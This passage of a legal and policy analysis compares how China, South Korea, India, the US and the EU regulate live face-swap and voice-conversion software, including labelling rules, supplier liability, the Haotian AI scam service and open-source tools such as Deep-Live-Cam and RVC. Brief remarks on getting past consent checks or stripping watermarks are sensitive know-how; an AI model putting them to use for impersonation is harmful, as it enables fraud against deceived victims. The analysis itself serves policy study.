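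For video, the standard requires text along an edge or in a corner of the opening frame. The characters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side (54 pixels on a 1,920 × 1,080 screen) and stay visible for at least two seconds, which is about 0.03% of a two-hour stream. The provider may repeat the label but does not have to. If a live session counts as an interactive interface, the text has to stay on screen throughout, which is much better for viewers. It is unclear whether a stream qualifies, because the standard illustrates that rule with chatbots and audio players.

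Audio can be labelled with either a spoken notice or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". In voice assistants, automated customer service and similar products with frequent exchanges, the beginning and end of the audio mean the beginning and end of each turn. If this applied to someone speaking through a converter, every reply would apparently include a notice or a burst of tones, which would make the converter close to unusable for the disabled speaker in case D. The measures accept a notice in the interface instead, but an ordinary phone call has no interface to display one.

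The exception in Article 9 of the measures matters more than these details. It lets a provider supply output without a visible or audible label if the user asks for it and the service agreement has made the user's own labelling duties clear. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Honest film-makers need such an exception, but a fraudster can also request unlabelled output. The employee in case A would then get no warning, although investigators would have a log. The log helps only if somebody reports the fraud in time and the account was not opened with a stolen identity.

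Users who publish AI-made content through an online platform must also declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The platform must label content as AI-made if it finds a metadata mark, possibly AI-made if the user has declared it, and suspected of being AI-made if it finds only traces of synthesis. A platform can apply the last two labels to a stream while it is running.

### AI presenters in live commerce

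The gap is smaller when the stream sells something. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *直播电商监督管理办法* (measures on live-stream commerce, 2025) took effect on 1 February 2026. According to *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* (Zhang, 2026), they are the first rules for the sector to cover AI-generated content such as virtual presenters.

Article 37 requires a seller who uses AI-generated images or video of a person to keep reminding consumers that the content is AI-generated. A two-second label at the start is not enough. The article covers pictures but not voices, so a seller who showed their own face and converted only their voice would fall under the general rules instead. Article 34 forbids sellers to use AI to impersonate others in commercial promotion and mislead consumers.

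The platform must also check the identity of sellers and presenters, and keep checking that presenters are who they claim to be. It must monitor streams, interrupt unlawful ones, and keep replays for at least three years after a sale. These checks and records give investigators evidence they usually lack after a private call. If a seller ignores an order to fix a missing label, or the case is serious, the fine is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). The fine is small in a market worth over 4.5 trillion yuan a year, but the internet regulator can also suspend the service.

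A further set of rules may cover "digital humans". *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) reports that the April draft includes figures driven by a real person. *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide for retailers by the Chinese lawyer 黄, explains that the words "digital human" would have to stay on display throughout. A full avatar controlled by a performer clearly fits the definition, but it is less certain that a face swap does, because the body and the room are still real. The rules were still a draft in August, when *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (陈, 2026), a law professor's commentary, praised the principle that whoever actually controls the figure should bear final responsibility.

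### What China's enforcement figures show

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announced in September 2026 that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. As Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports, the campaign also covered false information, vulgar content and harm to children, so the total does not show how many items involved impersonation. Four phone makers' app stores tightened their vetting and rechecked apps they already listed.

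On 6 November, Xinhua's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026) gave a narrower count of 47,000 items removed and 3,961 accounts penalised for impersonating public figures with AI. The published examples include accounts that copied celebrities' faces and voices to sell goods, and others that spoke in the first person as a celebrity to gain followers. None is identified as a live stream, and some of the accounts simply used stolen photographs. The figures show that platforms can remove a great deal under pressure from the regulator, but they don't show how often conversion services refused users, which we would need to know to judge whether the 2023 design works as intended.

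Courts provide another route. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines under which nobody may use AI to create or distribute recognisable replicas of people, including their faces and voices, without consent. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) adds that an AI service can be liable if someone notifies it of infringing output and it fails to act in time. Because the rule covers creating a replica as well as distributing it, it should apply to private calls, unlike Denmark's draft. Liability that depends on notice is poorly suited to live conversion, since the output lasts only as long as the call, but a complaint could still lead the service to block the same photograph or voice sample next time.

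### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a lighter version of the same idea. If a business provides AI-made sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality, Article 31 requires it to make clear to users that AI made them. The wording isn't limited to recordings, so it appears to cover live conversion. As in the EU, artistic works can carry a less intrusive notice. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects users or the market in South Korea.

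The Act defines users as people who receive an AI product or service. For a face-swap service, that is the performer, who already knows the face is swapped. The government's guidance also counts people who merely use AI as a tool to make their own content as users, and they have no duty to label it. The viewers of a stream or the employee on a call could therefore receive no notice, unless the service puts it in the picture itself.

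Fines go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A business can be fined for an unlabelled deepfake only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act does not require a service to check users' identities or ask for the consent of the person copied.

### India's 2026 amendments to its IT rules

India's amendments, in force since 20 February 2026, cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that a computer has created or altered so that it seems real and depicts a person or event convincingly. Altered live speech and video fit this definition. The amendments exclude good-faith editing, such as noise reduction, and changes that are made solely to improve accessibility or clarity and do not significantly alter the material. The accent conversion in case B and the assistive voice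 in case D might each qualify for these exclusions.

India's rules place the duties on intermediaries, meaning services that handle information on behalf of others. An intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic material must take reasonable technical steps to prevent unlawful uses, including deceptive portrayals of a real person's identity or voice. Labelling such a portrayal does not satisfy this duty. The intermediary must prominently label all other synthetic material made with the tool, with a spoken notice at the start of audio, and embed metadata or another record of origin where feasible.

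Social media services with at least five million registered users in India must also ask users to declare synthetic material before publication, and use technical measures to verify the declaration. A streamer can make the declaration before going live, but the platform can't verify it until the stream starts.

India's rules set no fine, but an intermediary that knowingly ignores them risks losing its legal protection from liability for what its users do. Platforms must also act within two hours when a person complains about an impersonation that includes altered images of them. That is very fast by international standards, but a 90-minute stream would end before the deadline.

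### The three designs compared

| | China | South Korea | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live audio and video | Covered, but the compulsory embedded mark needs a file | Apparently covered | Covered |
| Who carries the main duty | Conversion service, then the publishing platform and user | Business providing the AI | Service offering the tool, then large platforms |
| Consent of the person copied | Service must prompt the user to get it | Not required | Not required as such, but the service must try to block deceptive portrayals |
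| Check of the user's identity | Required | Not required | Not required for using the tool |
| Penalty | Under other laws; up to 100,000 yuan for an unlabelled AI presenter in live commerce | Up to 30 million won | Loss of protection from liability |

Of China's requirements, the identity check helps most with live calls because it leaves a record before the victim notices anything, even if nobody records the conversation. Some voice-cloning companies elsewhere voluntarily ask for proof of consent, but a customer they turn away can go to a less careful competitor.

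Identity checks would require a journalist's source who wants an unrecognisable voice, or an online gamer who hides hers to avoid abuse, to give her real name to the company providing the disguise. A breach of the company's database would expose the people with most reason to hide. In China the police can also obtain the records, and Article 4 of the deep synthesis provisions requires services to "adhere to the correct political direction", so the checks discourage political satire as well as fraud. A narrower rule might require identification only from users who imitate a real person. None of the three countries has adopted that distinction for identity checks.

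Article 2 of the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), also limits the provisions to internet information services within China. A fraudster who is abroad or runs a converter on his own computer uses no Chinese service that could check his identity or refuse him. South Korea claims jurisdiction over foreign businesses too, but it still needs a business to act against.

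### Case C under the three systems

If the streamer uses a commercial face-swap app in China, the app has to verify who he is, prompt him to get the celebrity's consent, and review the photograph he uploads. If it lets him continue, it must label the output unless he asks for an unlabelled version. In that case, he has to declare the AI content to the streaming platform himself. The celebrity can sue whether or not the output is labelled.

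The rules that apply then depend on how the streamer makes his money. If he sells goods, the live-commerce rules require a continuous reminder, and the stream is a forbidden impersonation if any viewers believe that the celebrity is recommending the product. If he lives on viewers' gifts, it is doubtful that he is selling anything, and he may need only the weaker general labels.

In South Korea the app's maker must give a notice, but the streamer probably has no duty to pass it on. In India the app should refuse the celebrity's face if the result is likely to deceive, and a large platform must ask the streamer whether his broadcast is synthetic.

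If the streamer switches to a free program on his own computer, the duties on the conversion service disappear in practice in all three countries. In China and India, the streaming platform still takes declarations and can cut the broadcast, and in China the streamer must still make a declaration. In South Korea, the AI Basic Act then gives viewers almost no protection.

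## Liability of those who make and sell the software

China regulates conversion services before anyone uses them. American law mostly waits until a user has harmed someone, and a court may then have to decide whether the software's supplier shares the blame. The supplier rarely deals with the victim, so maker liability depends on what the company built, what it knew and how it attracted customers. Legislators and courts rely on four tests:

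- Primary purpose: whether unlawful use is the main thing the product is for.
- Lack of other significant use: whether the product has any substantial lawful use.
- Inducement: whether the maker encouraged customers to break the law.
- Knowledge: whether the maker knew, or should have known, what customers would do.

The choice of legal test can decide a case. A face-swap program with many dishonest customers and a few honest ones might fail a primary-purpose test but pass one that requires only a significant lawful use.

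### Copyright cases from Betamax to Cox

Copyright law has the most developed rules on this. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because customers were taping television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as taping a programme to watch later. The Court did not require lawful taping to be the main use.

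*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses. Those uses did not protect the companies, because they had promoted the software as a way to copy music and films. They advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to filter out infringing files, and depended on heavy use for their revenue. The Court added that failing to filter would not be enough by itself to make a company liable.

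In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Supreme Court limited contributory liability (liability for helping someone else infringe) to these two situations. Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had received 163,148 infringement notices from record companies in roughly two years. According to the record companies, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

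All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven held that a supplier is liable only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use. A supplier is not liable merely for knowing that customers infringe and doing little about it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough.

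Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would also have allowed liability for suppliers who aid and abet. This requires an intent to help, which a court can sometimes infer from knowledge. She gives the example of someone who hands a gun to a person he knows for certain will shoot somebody. Cox would not have been liable under this approach either, because the notices identified a connection but not the person using it.

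If the police told the maker of a face-swap program that a named customer was using it to defraud companies, and the maker then renewed the customer's subscription, that knowledge would not make the maker liable under the majority's rule. Under Sotomayor's approach it might, because the maker would know who the fraudster was and what he was doing with the program.

*Cox* is a copyright decision, and nobody holds copyright in a face or voice, though the photograph a fraudster uploads may be protected. A court hearing a fraud or likeness claim could therefore apply a different test. Even so, the law firm Knobbe Martens writes in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* that the decision may have implications for generative AI services.

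A defrauded company that sued a software maker would probably allege aiding and abetting. Two recent Supreme Court decisions, both under federal statutes, show how hard such a claim can be to win. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned social media platforms that terrorists had used, and *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned gun makers whose weapons reached drug cartels. Both claims failed because the plaintiffs could not show that the defendants had meant to help. A plaintiff who cannot identify a specific crime that the supplier assisted must show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

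### Devices for secret listening

Congress was stricter about surveillance equipment. Section 2512 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to manufacture, sell or possess a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. A seller who merely had reason to know this is guilty, even if nobody has used the device. The maximum sentence is five years.

A Senate report from 1968, when Congress passed the law, gave examples of devices it covers, such as a transmitter hidden in a martini olive and a microphone disguised as a cuff link or fountain pen. The law doesn't cover an ordinary tape recorder, although someone can hide one. But advertising any device for secret interception, even an ordinary one, is a crime. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising StealthGenie, a phone app that secretly monitored calls and messages, and paid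 a $500,000 fine.

Section 2512, which bans devices primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications, does not apply to face swaps or voice conversion, because neither intercepts anything. Congress could write a similar ban on software primarily useful for deceiving people about who is calling, but it would be harder to apply. A microphone in a cuff link is suspicious because it is disguised, whereas film studios and fraudsters both want a convincing face swap, and developers serving either group try to remove flicker and match the lighting.

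Some features suggest more strongly that a program is meant to deceive, such as giving its virtual camera the name of a common physical webcam, stripping out the mark that EU law requires, or adjusting its output until it passes a bank's identity check. Some of these may have innocent reasons, such as compatibility with an old call program, but a ban on tools for defeating checks would be much narrower than a ban on realistic conversion. The rule against advertising would be easier to copy, because a prosecutor could use the seller's own words as evidence.

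### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act has been in force since July 2024. Its tool clause allows lawsuits against anyone who distributes software or another technology whose "primary purpose or function" is producing an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. The clause covers free distribution as well as sales, and it can apply to live conversion because it does not require a recording. Unlike the neighbouring clause on publishing a voice or likeness, it has no express knowledge requirement.

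The hard question is how to measure a primary function. Suppose a voice-conversion service has 950 hobbyist customers who each spend ten minutes imitating a celebrity without permission, and 50 studio customers that each produce 100 hours of speech with the speaker's consent.

Hobbyists: 950 × 10 minutes ≈ 158 hours

Studios: 50 × 100 hours = 5,000 hours

Measured by customers, 95% of the use is unauthorised, but measured by hours, 97% is authorised. The Act does not specify which measure to use. A court would probably also consider the software's design and marketing, but a developer can't know in advance how much each factor would affect the decision.

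### The NO FAKES bill

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would create a federal right in a person's voice and visual likeness. The bill defines a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation of an identifiable person. A replica can appear in a "transmission" as well as a recording, so a live face swap qualifies.

Someone who uses a replica is liable only for making it available to the public, which leaves out the private call in case A. The product clause works differently. It covers anyone who makes available to the public a product that meets any one of these conditions:

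- Its primary design is to produce replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation.
- It has only limited commercially significant use apart from that.
- The supplier, or someone acting with it, markets the product for that purpose.

The product must be public, but a company selling a program that imitates one named executive could be liable even if customers used it only on private calls.

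The same clause leaves out most conversion software, because a program that can imitate anybody is not designed to imitate a specifically identified individual. For these general tools, the bill also rules out direct and secondary liability for the replicas that users publish. The manager in case A would therefore have no claim against the maker of a general face-swap program. The employer would have none either, because the bill lets only the person imitated and certain licensees sue.

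The maker must also know that its product falls within the clause, or wilfully avoid finding out. A maker that is not an online service escapes liability if it removes or disables the product as soon as feasible after learning of the problem. This exemption works better for material on a website than for downloaded software, which may keep working after the download page is removed.

A company outside the bill's definition of an online service would owe $25,000 per product, or the injured person's losses plus the profits from the unauthorised use, whichever is greater. Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. Telling the public that a replica is AI-made would be no defence. The bill also preserves state claims against suppliers that existed on 2 January 2025, so the ELVIS tool clause would remain in force.

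The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 30 September, its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he worried that the bill might cover satire and the AI images President Trump shares.

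The bill exempts satire and parody, but the exemption depends on how someone uses a replica. The developer of an app that lets people speak as a particular senator cannot know whether each customer will use it for parody or to call donors while posing as the senator. Cruz's concern is therefore more persuasive for tools than for finished works. A developer could still reduce the risk by advertising the app only for comedy and refusing to supply anyone it caught using the app for fraud.

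### What the FTC proposed for suppliers

In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover the impersonation of individuals and to make suppliers liable. A company would break the rule if it provided goods or services knowing, or having reason to know, that customers would use them for unlawful impersonation. An earlier version had no explicit knowledge requirement, and businesses objected that it could punish innocent suppliers.

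This test fits case A much better than the NO FAKES product clause, because it would not matter whether the software was for imitating one person or anybody. The test's weakness is that "reason to know" is vague. Every voice-cloning company knows that some customers will commit fraud. If that general knowledge were enough, the test would come close to strict liability (liability without fault). If the FTC instead had to prove there had been warnings about a particular customer, a company could protect itself by not investigating.

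The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule, and the FTC has since become more cautious about suppliers of AI tools. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate detailed product reviews, for giving customers the means to deceive. In December 2025 it set aside the resulting order, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. The FTC can still act against a supplier under its general power over deceptive practices, but the Rytr reversal suggests it would want evidence of more than the potential for misuse.

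### The EU ban on systems for intimate images

The EU now holds providers responsible for foreseeable misuse, but only where it produces sexual material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices. The bans were set to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

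According to the regulation's recitals, which explain the law but do not bind on their own, providers may not supply a system intended to make such material. They also may not supply a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make it, unless they have taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The measures must take account of likely attempts to get around them, at least those that need no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

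A general live face-swap program puts the chosen face on whoever is in front of the camera. If the performer is naked, the result is a realistic intimate video of the person whose face was chosen. This is foreseeable and happens every time. A provider could check incoming frames for nudity and stop the swap when it detects any.

A provider should not be able to rely on the recitals to exempt face swaps from the ban. According to the recitals, the ban doesn't cover manipulation of existing intimate material that neither increases the exposure nor alters the sexual activity. A provider might argue that a face swap leaves the performer's body exactly as exposed as before, but it also exposes a person who was not in the picture at all. The examples in the recitals are minor edits, such as a changed background or better contrast. On a live stream, there may also be no pre-existing material.

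While the EU was negotiating the ban, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when others misuse their systems or jailbreak them (trick them past their safeguards). The non-profit was especially concerned about open-source AI. The final text partly meets this objection, because safeguards only have to be reasonable for the particular system, and later corrections can take account of how the provider released it. But a provider still has to anticipate simple ways around its safeguards.

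The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the ban as rushed and points out that companies can still export systems the EU prohibits. This could let an EU company lawfully export conversion software for video calls that it could not sell at home.

There is no equivalent ban for fraud. An older paragraph of Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. A regulator could try to use this paragraph against a product built for scammers, but the supplier would argue that the human does most of the deceiving in live conversion.

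### A voice changer for gamers and an accent converter

A typical voice changer for gamers offers invented voices, such as those of a robot, a monster or a stranger of a different age. Hiding your identity and playing a character are substantial lawful uses, so the maker would not be liable under the test in *Sony* and *Cox*. The ELVIS and NO FAKES clauses do not cover such software either, because an invented voice does not belong to an identifiable individual.

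That could change if the company added a library of real people's voices. The program would still have general uses, but a downloadable voice sold under a living singer's name might count as a separate product, and its only function is to imitate her. The NO FAKES clause would fit that product well. A company that lets customers upload and share voices would have a similar problem once it received a complaint about a particular voice, though the bill might treat it as an online service and protect it if it removed the voice quickly.

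Makers and sellers of accent converters, as in case B, are less likely to be liable, because the software aims to keep the agent's own voice recognisable and the agent is speaking. Given the ELVIS Act, a careful employer might still get the agent's written permission, because the software produces that agent's voice and an employee told to use it has not clearly authorised this.

The supplier's main risk is a dishonest customer. If a call centre posed as the US tax authority and used an accent converter to make its foreign callers more believable, the supplier would not be liable merely because the software worked well. It could be liable under the FTC's proposal if its support staff had listened to the calls while adjusting the settings, because they would then have had reason to know about the impersonation.

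### Haotian AI

Haotian AI is a Chinese face-swapping service sold through the messaging app Telegram. The technology news site 404 Media tested the software and found that the company demonstrated it as a way to impersonate at least one US police department, according to beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. The investigation linked the company to Chinese money-laundering networks and to businesses serving scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Haotian had earned its creators more than $4 million.

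The advertising gives prosecutors less explicit evidence of criminal intent than they would want. *Deepfake-as-a-Service*, by the security company TEHTRIS, found that some messages appeared to target pig butchering, a scam in which fraudsters build a relationship with a victim over weeks or months before taking their money. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI* quotes an advertisement boasting of hundreds of programmers and dozens of servers, but suggests only that it might have been meant for the bosses of scam compounds. Another advertisement, a clip described by the Vietnamese anti-scam site Chongluadao, turns a woman into the actress Gal Gadot, who blows a kiss and passes a hand across her face without the video stuttering.

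The demonstration with the police department is the best evidence of inducement, because it is hard to think of an honest customer who needs to look like a police officer on a call. Records of technical support may be just as useful to a prosecutor or plaintiff. 404 Media concluded that the software was probably based on open-source tools and that customers were paying for help in using it. Staff who set up a customer's software may learn what the customer does with it. Messages proving that staff knew could support a charge of aiding wire fraud or conspiracy without any new law on software.

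The NO FAKES product clause would work badly here. Gadot could argue that Haotian had marketed its software as a tool for imitating her. The manager in case A could not, because no advertisement mentions him, and a police department could not, because it is not an individual. The minimum award of $25,000 would be less than 1% of the reported $4 million, though Gadot could claim profits from the use of her likeness instead. The ELVIS tool clause doesn't require the individual to be specifically identified, so it would fit better if Tennessee's courts had jurisdiction.

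| Rule | Voice changer with invented voices | Accent converter | Haotian AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright test in *Cox*, if a court borrowed it | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if the marketing encouraged unlawful use |
| ELVIS tool clause | Not liable | Not liable if the agent agrees | Probably liable |
| NO FAKES product clause | Not liable | Not liable | Perhaps liable to people shown in its advertisements |
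| FTC supplier proposal | Liable only with knowledge or reason to know | Liable only with knowledge or reason to know | Liable |
| EU intimate-material ban | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply | Applies if safeguards are inadequate and the product is on the EU market |

### What vendors do voluntarily

Many commercial vendors already take precautions. One is a consent recording, in which the customer or the person being copied reads out a statement, and the software can compare that voice with the sample to be cloned. Microsoft requires such a statement for its custom voices and approves customers individually. Some companies block particular voices, as ElevenLabs has done with clones of certain political figures. Others check customers' identities or payment details, and Resemble AI adds an inaudible watermark.

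In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio with each company's product. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify had no technical means of checking that the speaker had consented, and only required the customer to tick a box or make a similar declaration.

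Descript and Resemble AI made unauthorised cloning harder. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI asked for audio recorded on the spot for the first clone. A customer might still get around these checks by playing another recording into the microphone or using a different company's clone to read the statement. Four companies, including Descript, required only a name, an email address or both to open an account, so a company can check for consent without verifying who its customers are.

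Consumer Reports tested voice cloning that turns typed text into an audio file. It did not test live conversion, and the companies may have changed their checks since. Its findings on consent still apply fairly directly, because a live converter that imitates a real person also needs a sample of that person's voice, and the vendor could ask for consent when the customer provides it.

Checks on later use are harder to apply to live conversion than to text-to-speech. Consumer Reports suggested that companies block phrases common in scams, which is simple when the customer types the words. With live conversion, the vendor would have to run speech recognition on private conversations, and if the program runs on the customer's own computer, the vendor may receive no data at all.

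### Strict duties and their costs

The first argument for strict duties is that vendors can prevent the harm more easily than the people being deceived. The employee in case A has seconds to judge a familiar face, whereas the vendor can ask for proof of consent before the call. If these checks are voluntary, customers can switch to a vendor that skips them. A legal duty would remove the advantage of skipping them, at least for companies that regulators can find.

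Full strict liability would go much further than a duty to check. Imagine an honest service with 100,000 customers who each pay $10 a year. If one customer in 10,000 uses it for a fraud that costs the victim $150,000, the vendor's position is:

Revenue: 100,000 × $10 = $1 million

Losses: 10 × $150,000 = $1.5 million

The service would have to close, although 99.99% of its customers did nothing wrong. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the dual-use objection that liability for every fraud could take a tool away from the actors, anonymous sources and gamers who use it lawfully, while Haotian AI kept selling through Telegram.

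Disabled users also object to consent recordings. A person who can no longer speak clearly may be unable to read the required statement aloud, and their current voice may no longer match the one the software is supposed to restore. A strict rule could therefore prevent the speaker in case D from getting a copy of their own voice. Legislators could allow other evidence, such as old family recordings together with confirmation from a relative or speech therapist. Fraudsters could abuse this exception, but a human could review the small number of such requests.

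The burden would be heavier for small developers. A company with thousands of subscribers can spread the cost of identity checks and legal advice, while a student who publishes a converter on a website may have no revenue. Regulating unpaid open-source developers also raises questions about free-speech protection for code. A duty based on what is reasonable for a particular product, as in the EU's ban on intimate-image systems, handles these differences better than a fixed list of measures, but leaves small developers less certain when they have done enough.

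The evidence favours separate rules for marketing and safeguards. A company that sells software for impersonating the police or defrauding people should be liable whatever else the software can do, and the inducement test in *Grokster* shows how a court could decide this. For general tools that copy real people, a duty to take reasonable steps to check consent would address the gap in safeguards that Consumer Reports found, without making vendors liable for every fraud committed with their software. Products that only invent voices or preserve the speaker's own do not need this duty.

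## Conversion software released as open source

A duty to check consent depends on a company that supplies the software and knows its customers. Much live conversion software has no such company, because volunteers publish the source code, the editable instructions that make up a program, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Even Haotian AI was probably built on such code.

### Three popular projects

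Deep-Live-Cam replaces a face on a webcam feed using one photograph of the person to imitate. Its developers advertise a live deepfake in three clicks. On 17 November 2026 it had 98,186 stars and 14,329 forks on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, according to *Deep-Live-Cam*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and fork it to make a copy they can change. Both figures have grown by nearly 150% since November 2024, when Ecosyste.ms listed 39,728 stars and 5,810 forks.

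DeepFaceLive dates from 2020. Its main page offered ready-made faces, nearly all of people who do not exist, though one was of Keanu Reeves. Users could also supply a single photograph or train a model on a particular person. The author has since archived the project, making it read-only, and last changed it in November 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DeepFaceLive*.

Retrieval-based Voice Conversion (RVC) is open-source software that converts one person's voice into another's. Its developers say ten minutes or less of recorded speech is enough to train a good model of someone's voice. Star History's *RVC-Project/Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI* (2026), which tracks the project's popularity on GitHub, lists about 38,900 stars and 5,300 forks.

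| Project | Licence | Stars | Latest recorded change | What the developers ask of users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep-Live-Cam | AGPL-3.0 | 98,186 (November 2026) | November 2026 | Get consent to use a real face, and label deepfakes shared online |
| DeepFaceLive | GPL-3.0 | 27,443 (January 2025) | November 2024 | Nothing on its main page in 2024 |
| RVC | MIT, with an added line | About 38,900 (October 2026) | November 2024, as of March 2025 | Accept full responsibility |

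All three licences allow commercial use. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, so a company can build a closed-source product on RVC. The GPL and AGPL require anyone who distributes a changed version to release its source code, and the AGPL also requires this of anyone who offers a changed version as an online service. A seller of scam tools that hid its changes to Deep-Live-Cam could therefore face a copyright claim from the developers.

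Deep-Live-Cam relies on a face-swapping model from another project, InsightFace, which has its own licence. Deep-Live-Cam's developers remind users that the model is for non-commercial research only. The streamer in case C, who earns money from his broadcasts, would probably breach that condition even though the AGPL allows commercial use.

### Safeguards in code that anyone can edit

Deep-Live-Cam contains a check intended to block nudity, graphic content and sensitive material such as war footage. Its developers say they may shut the project down or add watermarks if the law requires it. Roop, the earlier program whose code Deep-Live-Cam builds on, had similar terms and its own measures against nudity.

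None of this addresses case A. The fraudster's picture shows a manager in an office, which a filter for nudity and violence would not block. The request to label deepfakes applies to sharing them online, which hardly describes a private call. RVC's developers ask for less. The project's *MIT License* (2023), whose copyright holders include liujing04 and 源文雨, adds a line in Chinese stating that the author has no control over the software and that anyone who uses it, or spreads the voices it produces, bears full responsibility.

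A consent check or watermark in open-source conversion software restricts only the people who leave it in place. When a company converts faces on its own servers, the customer sends a photograph and gets back a video, and cannot change the steps in between. When the program runs on the user's computer, the user controls all of those steps. Open-source software also gives the user readable code and permission to change it, and the developer will not normally learn that someone has done so.

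Written terms have the same weakness. Users of the official version of Applio, a voice conversion tool, must follow terms of use that call for respect for privacy and intellectual property. But the terms don't apply to significantly modified versions, and the code is under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to modify it.

Default settings still matter because many users will never open the code. A watermark that is on by default would appear in the output of every streamer and prankster who downloads the standard version.

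### Who is the provider under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those covered by the transparency duties in Article 50 or the bans in Article 5. In point 23 of its guidelines, the European Commission concludes that providers and deployers of open-source systems must follow the same marking and labelling rules as others. Point 24 excludes people who publish only components, such as models, data or software tools that others build into a system, as long as the component is not itself an AI system.

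Deep-Live-Cam looks like a complete system because it has an interface, downloads the models it needs when it first runs, and produces a swapped face. The face-swapping model looks like a component, since it does nothing until another program gives it images. RVC exists in both forms, as an application with its own interface and as a library, RVC-Project's *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion*, for programmers to build into other software. Oddly, the developer of a simple interface may therefore have a marking duty while the developer of the model that makes the swap convincing has none.

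The table lists the likely roles of a volunteer who publishes a face-swap program, a packager who turns it into an app, and a user who runs the app on calls.

| What the person does | Likely role | Duty under Article 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteer publishes a complete program under their own name | Provider, if publication counts as putting it on the market | Mark the output |
| Volunteer publishes only a model or library | Supplier of a component | None, though the Commission encourages marking |
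| Packager modifies the program and releases it under a new name | Provider of a new system | Mark the output |
| Packager passes the program on unchanged, under the volunteer's name | Distributor | None |
| User runs the app at work | Deployer | Label deep fakes |
| User runs the app privately | Outside the deployer duties | None |

The Commission adds that when a packager becomes a provider, the original provider remains responsible for the original system. Both therefore have to mark output, and a packager cannot defend an app that fails to do so by arguing that the original code didn't mark output either.

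The volunteer's position is the most uncertain. The Act covers free software, but it defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A student who posts a converter once and does no further work on it can fairly argue that this is not commercial. The argument is weaker for Deep-Live-Cam, whose developers offer a ready-built version for non-technical users with "special priority support". They have said they would add watermarks if legally required, and they may have to, because the marking duty now covers older programs too.

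Deep-Live-Cam has had 85 contributors. A provider is defined by whose name the system carries, so the term applies to whoever runs the project and not to someone who fixed a bug in it.

A fraudster who removes the marking from a program and uses the result might become a provider as well as a deployer, since a provider can put a system into service for its own use. He would then have another duty, but he would probably ignore it.

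### Marking the model itself

The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice asked signatories who release open-weight models to build a mark into the weights during training. Weights are the numbers a model learns, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Output from any program built on a marked model would carry the mark unless someone deliberately removed it.

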